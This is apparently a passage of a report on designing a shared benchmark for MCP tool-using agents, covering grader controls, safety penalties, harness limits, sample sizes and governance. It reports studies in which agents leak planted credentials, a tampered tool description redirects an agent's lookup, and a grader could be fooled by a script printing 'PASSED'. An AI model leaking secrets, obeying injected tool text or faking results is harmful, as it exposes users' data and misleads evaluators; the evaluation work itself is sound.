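Before releasing a task, its designers should run several controls through the grader. Each of the controls below would have caught a fault in an existing benchmark:

| Control | Correct verdict | Fault it would have caught |
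|---|---|---|
| Agent that does nothing | Fail | It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks |
| Reference solution | Pass | 104 of 750 DynamicMCPBench recordings failed their own checks |
| Different valid solution | Pass | A SWE-bench Verified task required a function name that the issue never mentioned |
| Plausible wrong solution | Fail | A SWE-Bench Pro task never tested registration without an email address |
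| Attempt to fake the result | Fail | SWE-Bench Pro's old grader would have accepted a script that printed "PASSED" |

On tasks where the agent should refuse, the first control works only if the grader checks the agent's lookups and explanation as well as the records.

Designers can't foresee every valid solution, so these controls won't remove all errors, but they take little time compared with writing a task.

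### Penalties for harmful side effects

An agent can complete a task and still do damage. In ShellBench, 40,871 attempts met every correctness criterion, but 4,560 of them (11.2%) failed a safety criterion.

*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leak credentials when no attacker is involved. The researchers planted fake passwords and access keys in files, databases and web pages, then gave agents routine work across eight MCP servers. A program searched the agents' tool calls for the planted text and recorded a leak if an agent read a credential in one place and wrote it somewhere else.

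Some of the 147 tasks told the agent to copy everything, so copying a key was part of the job. Others asked only for a summary, report or script, which the agent could write without the key. On these tasks, the five models leaked secrets in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs. MiniMax-M2.7 had the highest leak rate, but it would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only finished work, because it produced the requested work most often, in 92.2% of runs.

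The rate depended heavily on the kind of task. When GPT-5.4 had to save information from a web page, it leaked secrets unnecessarily in 66.7% of runs, but it never did so when moving information between files. A benchmark designer could make a model look safe or dangerous by choosing certain tasks, which is another reason to state a sampling frame.

Detailed instructions for handling secrets cut GPT-5.4's rate of unnecessary leaks from 13.9% to 0.3%, with little effect on how much work it completed. The safety results therefore apply to a model together with its instructions, and a benchmark has to publish both. The program that checked for leaks missed any secret that an agent had paraphrased or encoded, so the true rates could be higher.

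*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapts tasks from MCP-Universe into 245 cases, each with one of 20 kinds of attack. In one case, a user asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, but a tampered tool description makes the agent look up Tesla instead. One grader checks whether the agent did what the user wanted, and another checks whether the attack worked.

Zong and colleagues found that models better at completing tasks tended to be worse at resisting attacks. Part of this tradeoff may be an artefact, because an agent that stops before reaching the tampered tool is never exposed to the attack. Scoring the task and the attack separately helps, but a benchmark should also combine the two verdicts for each run.

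The main score in a shared benchmark should be the percentage of runs in which the agent completes the task without causing any of the harms on a published list. An agent that refuses every task would score zero, and so would one that completes every task but leaks a password each time.

The list of safety failures should be short and cover clear damage, such as deleting unrelated records, exposing secrets or paying twice. ShellBench uses a broader definition, and in one of its tasks 646 of 846 attempts failed a safety criterion because their plan did not account for picking up a child from school. That omission is serious, but it is a different kind of failure from sending someone's password to a stranger.

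### An open harness with fixed limits

Scale AI's changes to MCP-Atlas raised one model's score by 17 points, so the organisers of a shared benchmark should publish its harness, including the instructions to the model, and number each version. After a change, they should rerun some older systems so readers can see how much of a new score comes from the harness.

A shared MCP benchmark should also test leading models in a second harness. ShellBench's results suggest that the harness can matter as much as the choice among the best models, and Hardy and colleagues' analysis shows that adding tasks can't make up for using only one harness.

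The benchmark would need a time limit tested in trial runs. Lv and colleagues calculated what their models would have scored under different limits. The average score was 53.3% at 300 seconds, 55.8% at 600 and 56.2% at 900. So 600 seconds was long enough for nearly all the runs that would succeed, but 300 seconds, the limit used in the mcpbr experiment, was not.

A trial run can also expose broken environments. Supermodel Tools found that 46.3% of the agent's command-line calls failed when the server was connected, and attributed this to software missing from the containers. Runs without the server presumably had the same problem, but an agent that can't run the project's code may depend more than usual on a code-analysis server.

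If a payment request times out after the payment has gone through, a harness that automatically retries it may charge the customer twice. Mehan notes that MCP's failed tool results have no standard field indicating whether the call is safe to repeat. He triggered 21 failures on ten servers, and none of the error messages included that information. The servers marked three of the failures as successes.

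Mehan deliberately avoided timeouts and half-finished actions, so his sample doesn't show what servers report in the most dangerous cases. Until servers supply this information, the harness should automatically retry only calls that just read data. The agent can decide how to handle the others.

### Repeated runs and cost

The benchmark should run every task several times and publish both pass@1 and pass^k, because models with nearly the same pass@1 can differ widely in consistency, as they did on ThinkingBox.

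A shared benchmark should report cost beside the score. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts at an estimated $1.10 each, while GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at $0.19. Few people would pay nearly six times as much for one extra point, but a ranking by score alone would put Astra first. The estimates use list prices and leave out some costs, such as unlogged retries.

### How many tasks a server comparison needs

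In the mcpbr experiment, 73 of 500 tasks, or 14.6%, had different outcomes with and without the server. That rate makes it possible to estimate how many tasks a paired comparison needs:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

Here d is the share of tasks with different outcomes and δ is the difference in success rate that the test should detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the server makes no difference, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. For three percentage points,

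n ≈ 7.84 × 0.146 / 0.03² ≈ 1,270

or about 1,300 tasks with a small margin. Halving the difference that the test can detect takes four times as many tasks:

| Difference to detect | Paired tasks | Cost of the runs | Expert hours to write the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 points (mcpbr's result) | 210 | $190 | 970 |
| 5 points | 460 | $410 | 2,100 |
| 3 points | 1,270 | $1,140 | 5,800 |
| 2 points | 2,860 | $2,560 | 13,200 |
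| 1 point | 11,400 | $10,200 | 52,000 |

The costs are based on mcpbr's average of about 89 cents for a pair of runs, and the hours are based on MCP-Atlas's average of 4.6 per task. Both would differ for another model or kind of task, but writing the tasks would be the main expense.

Repeating each task can therefore save money. Suppose half of the 14.6% came from chance variation between runs, and the other half from tasks on which the server does help or hurt. With four runs per condition, the chance part falls to a quarter, and about 800 tasks are enough to detect a three-point difference. The extra runs add about $1,700 but save some 2,200 hours of expert work. The real split is unknown because Supermodel Tools ran each task only once per condition.

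Each kind of server also needs its own set of tasks, because email tasks can't test a database server. A first edition could cover three kinds with 210 tasks each, which would take about 2,900 hours to write. It would detect a loss as large as the one in the mcpbr experiment, but not small differences between good servers, which it should report as ties.

### Private tasks, audits and a retirement date

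Some tasks should stay private, as half of MCP-Atlas's do, so that the organisers can look for signs of contamination. Private tasks still reach AI companies when a tester runs those companies' models online, so the organisers need agreements that the companies won't store the tasks or train on them.

The tasks in the private set need to be replaced over time. Lv and colleagues repeated their process on 11,638 later tool-using sessions and got 34 new tasks. At that rate, replacing several hundred tasks a year from usage logs would require a great deal of data.

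People outside the project should also audit the grading. They need to review passes as well as failures, because an audit of failures alone can miss tests that are too lenient. Reviewing 300 attempts would take about 54 hours at the pace of Vaghasiya and colleagues' reviewers. If the true error rate were around 13%, that sample would be large enough to estimate it to within about four percentage points.

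Auditors need complete records of the runs. ShellBench's results lack a final list of which attempts counted, and Koc and colleagues acknowledge that readers need one to check how retries and missing runs were handled. The archived records reproduce the scores for only 79 of ShellBench's 94 combinations of model and harness.

Finally, each edition should have a retirement date, because a benchmark can stay in use after it has stopped being useful, as SWE-bench Verified did. An MCP benchmark will probably become outdated sooner, since the protocol now has two releases a year. The organisers could replace each edition after a year, or earlier if the best system's failure rate falls to the estimated share of faulty tasks. Once it does, higher scores may reflect faults in the tasks more than the systems' abilities.

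### What existing benchmarks already provide

No existing benchmark meets all of these requirements, but most of the parts exist:

| Requirement | *MCP-Atlas* | MCPMark | Toolathlon | DynamicMCPBench | mcpbr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | Models | Models | Models | Models | Servers |
| Tasks | 1,000 | 127 | 108 | 750 | 500 |
| Tasks from a record of real requests | No | No | No | No | Yes, GitHub issues |
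| Repeatable conditions | Partly, some services are live | Yes, restored starting data | Partly, some facts are live | Yes, replay | Yes, containers |
| End-state grading | No, judge checks the answer | Yes | Yes | No, checks mostly cover tool calls | Yes, hidden tests |
| Penalty for side effects | No | Only if a script checks for them | Only if a script checks for them | Yes, on some tasks | Only if a test breaks |
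| Checks on the grading | Several judges, outside audit | Experts tested scripts on wrong results | Scripts, with a later "Verified" task list | People reviewed one model's results | Inherits SWE-bench Verified's checks and faults |
| Private tasks | Yes, half | No | No | New tasks can be generated | No |

The mcpbr column describes its experiment on SWE-bench Verified, but mcpbr can run other sets of tasks, so it could provide the server track once someone writes suitable tasks. MCPMark is the best example to follow for the graders, and MCP-Atlas is the best for the private tasks. The largest gap is in the third row, because only mcpbr uses real requests, and those are about programming.

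### The case against one shared benchmark

Companies would be tempted to train their models for a single shared benchmark. They could generate thousands of similar tasks, and server developers could tune their tool descriptions to the public examples. SWE-bench shows that this danger is real, but also that a benchmark can stay useful for several years. Some of the tuning would help users too, since clearer error messages are also useful outside the benchmark. Private tasks and yearly editions would limit the tuning that doesn't help them. The server track should also count completed tasks, so that exaggerated tool descriptions don't raise a server's score by themselves.

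Buyers could instead run tests on their own work. Such tests give a company the best evidence for its own purposes, but few companies can put together enough tasks. At mcpbr's rate of disagreement, a company with 80 tasks could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. A shared benchmark can narrow the choice to a few systems, and its open harness would save the company from building its own.

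A more serious objection is that the ranking may not predict which system works best in practice. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose judging leaderboards by predictive validity, meaning how well a system's rank on known tasks predicts its rank on new ones.

The main evidence comes from a 149-team competition based on an MCP benchmark for industrial maintenance. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Between the public and hidden rankings, it was 0.69 for 20 teams in the planning contest and −0.13 for 13 teams in the execution contest.

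With only 13 teams, the true correlation in the execution contest could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. A strong positive relationship is therefore unlikely, but this is only weak evidence that the rankings were unrelated. The planning result is more encouraging, though the true correlation there could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.87. Many teams had the same public score, which makes the order less informative.

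Patel and colleagues propose three increasingly difficult tests of a leaderboard:

- **New tasks of the same kind.** The organisers rank systems on some of the tasks and check whether the order holds on the others.
- **A different subject.** They rank systems on tasks about chillers, for example, and check the order on tasks about hydraulic pumps.
- **Changed wording.** They rename "Chiller 6" to "Unit-CHX-06", rephrase the request or add irrelevant details.

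They would consider their position refuted if, among other possible results, the rankings correlated at 0.85 or more in at least two of these tests. They deserve credit for setting such conditions in advance, but they have not run the experiment.

All three tests are also internal to the benchmark. To find out whether its ranking predicts performance on real work, the organisers would have to persuade companies to run many of the same systems on their own tasks and share the results. This is the most important check a new benchmark could include, and its designers should plan it before they publish a ranking. If the ranking correlated poorly with the companies' results, the benchmark could still expose unsafe agents and harmful servers, but buyers should not use it to choose between two good systems.

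Agents may also switch from MCP to command-line programs for many jobs. End-state grading would still work, and the tasks would remain usable even if MCP disappeared. Testers could include the command line as an option in the server track, and it would be a useful result if it did better than every MCP server.

The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise* reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. The figure comes from an organisation that promotes MCP, and it measures how much MCP is used rather than how useful it is, but growth on this scale makes a shared test more valuable.

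### Who could run it

The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation fund that now hosts MCP, is an obvious candidate to run a shared benchmark. In September 2026 it launched a certificate for people who work with the protocol, with a two-hour multiple-choice exam on subjects such as MCP's architecture and security. The exam may help employers choose engineers, but it doesn't test servers.

The Agentic AI Foundation's working groups address the problem more directly. *Working Groups* describes one that aims to define accuracy and reliability for agents, and how agents should recover from failures. The security group wants to establish "the industry benchmark for secure agentic operations", including methods for testing agents against attackers. Here "benchmark" seems to mean a standard of good practice rather than a set of scored tasks, but the group's work could supply the list of harms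 that the main score needs.

The foundation's blog has also featured MCP Checker, an open-source tool from Red Hat engineers for cases where a server's code passes every test but agents using the server still fail. Such tools address a weakness of conformance tests, which check only whether a server follows the protocol and so can miss a compliant server that makes agents perform worse.

The Agentic AI Foundation has a conflict of interest, however. Anthropic and OpenAI helped found it, and the benchmark would rank their models. The foundation says that its technical committee has one representative from each of its eight Platinum members, and that Platinum members chair the working groups. Other possible organisers have similar problems. Scale AI sells data to AI developers, and the OpenClaw Foundation's harness was one of the five in ShellBench. That harness came third on average, so there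 is no sign that ShellBench favoured it, but readers shouldn't have to wonder whether it did.

One solution would be to divide the work. The foundation could pay for the benchmark, publish the harness and ask server developers to add the reset tools. A university or nonprofit with no product in the ranking could write the private tasks and run the tests, and a separate group could audit the results. Member companies could comment on the rules and challenge individual verdicts, but they should not see the private tasks or decide when to retire an edition.
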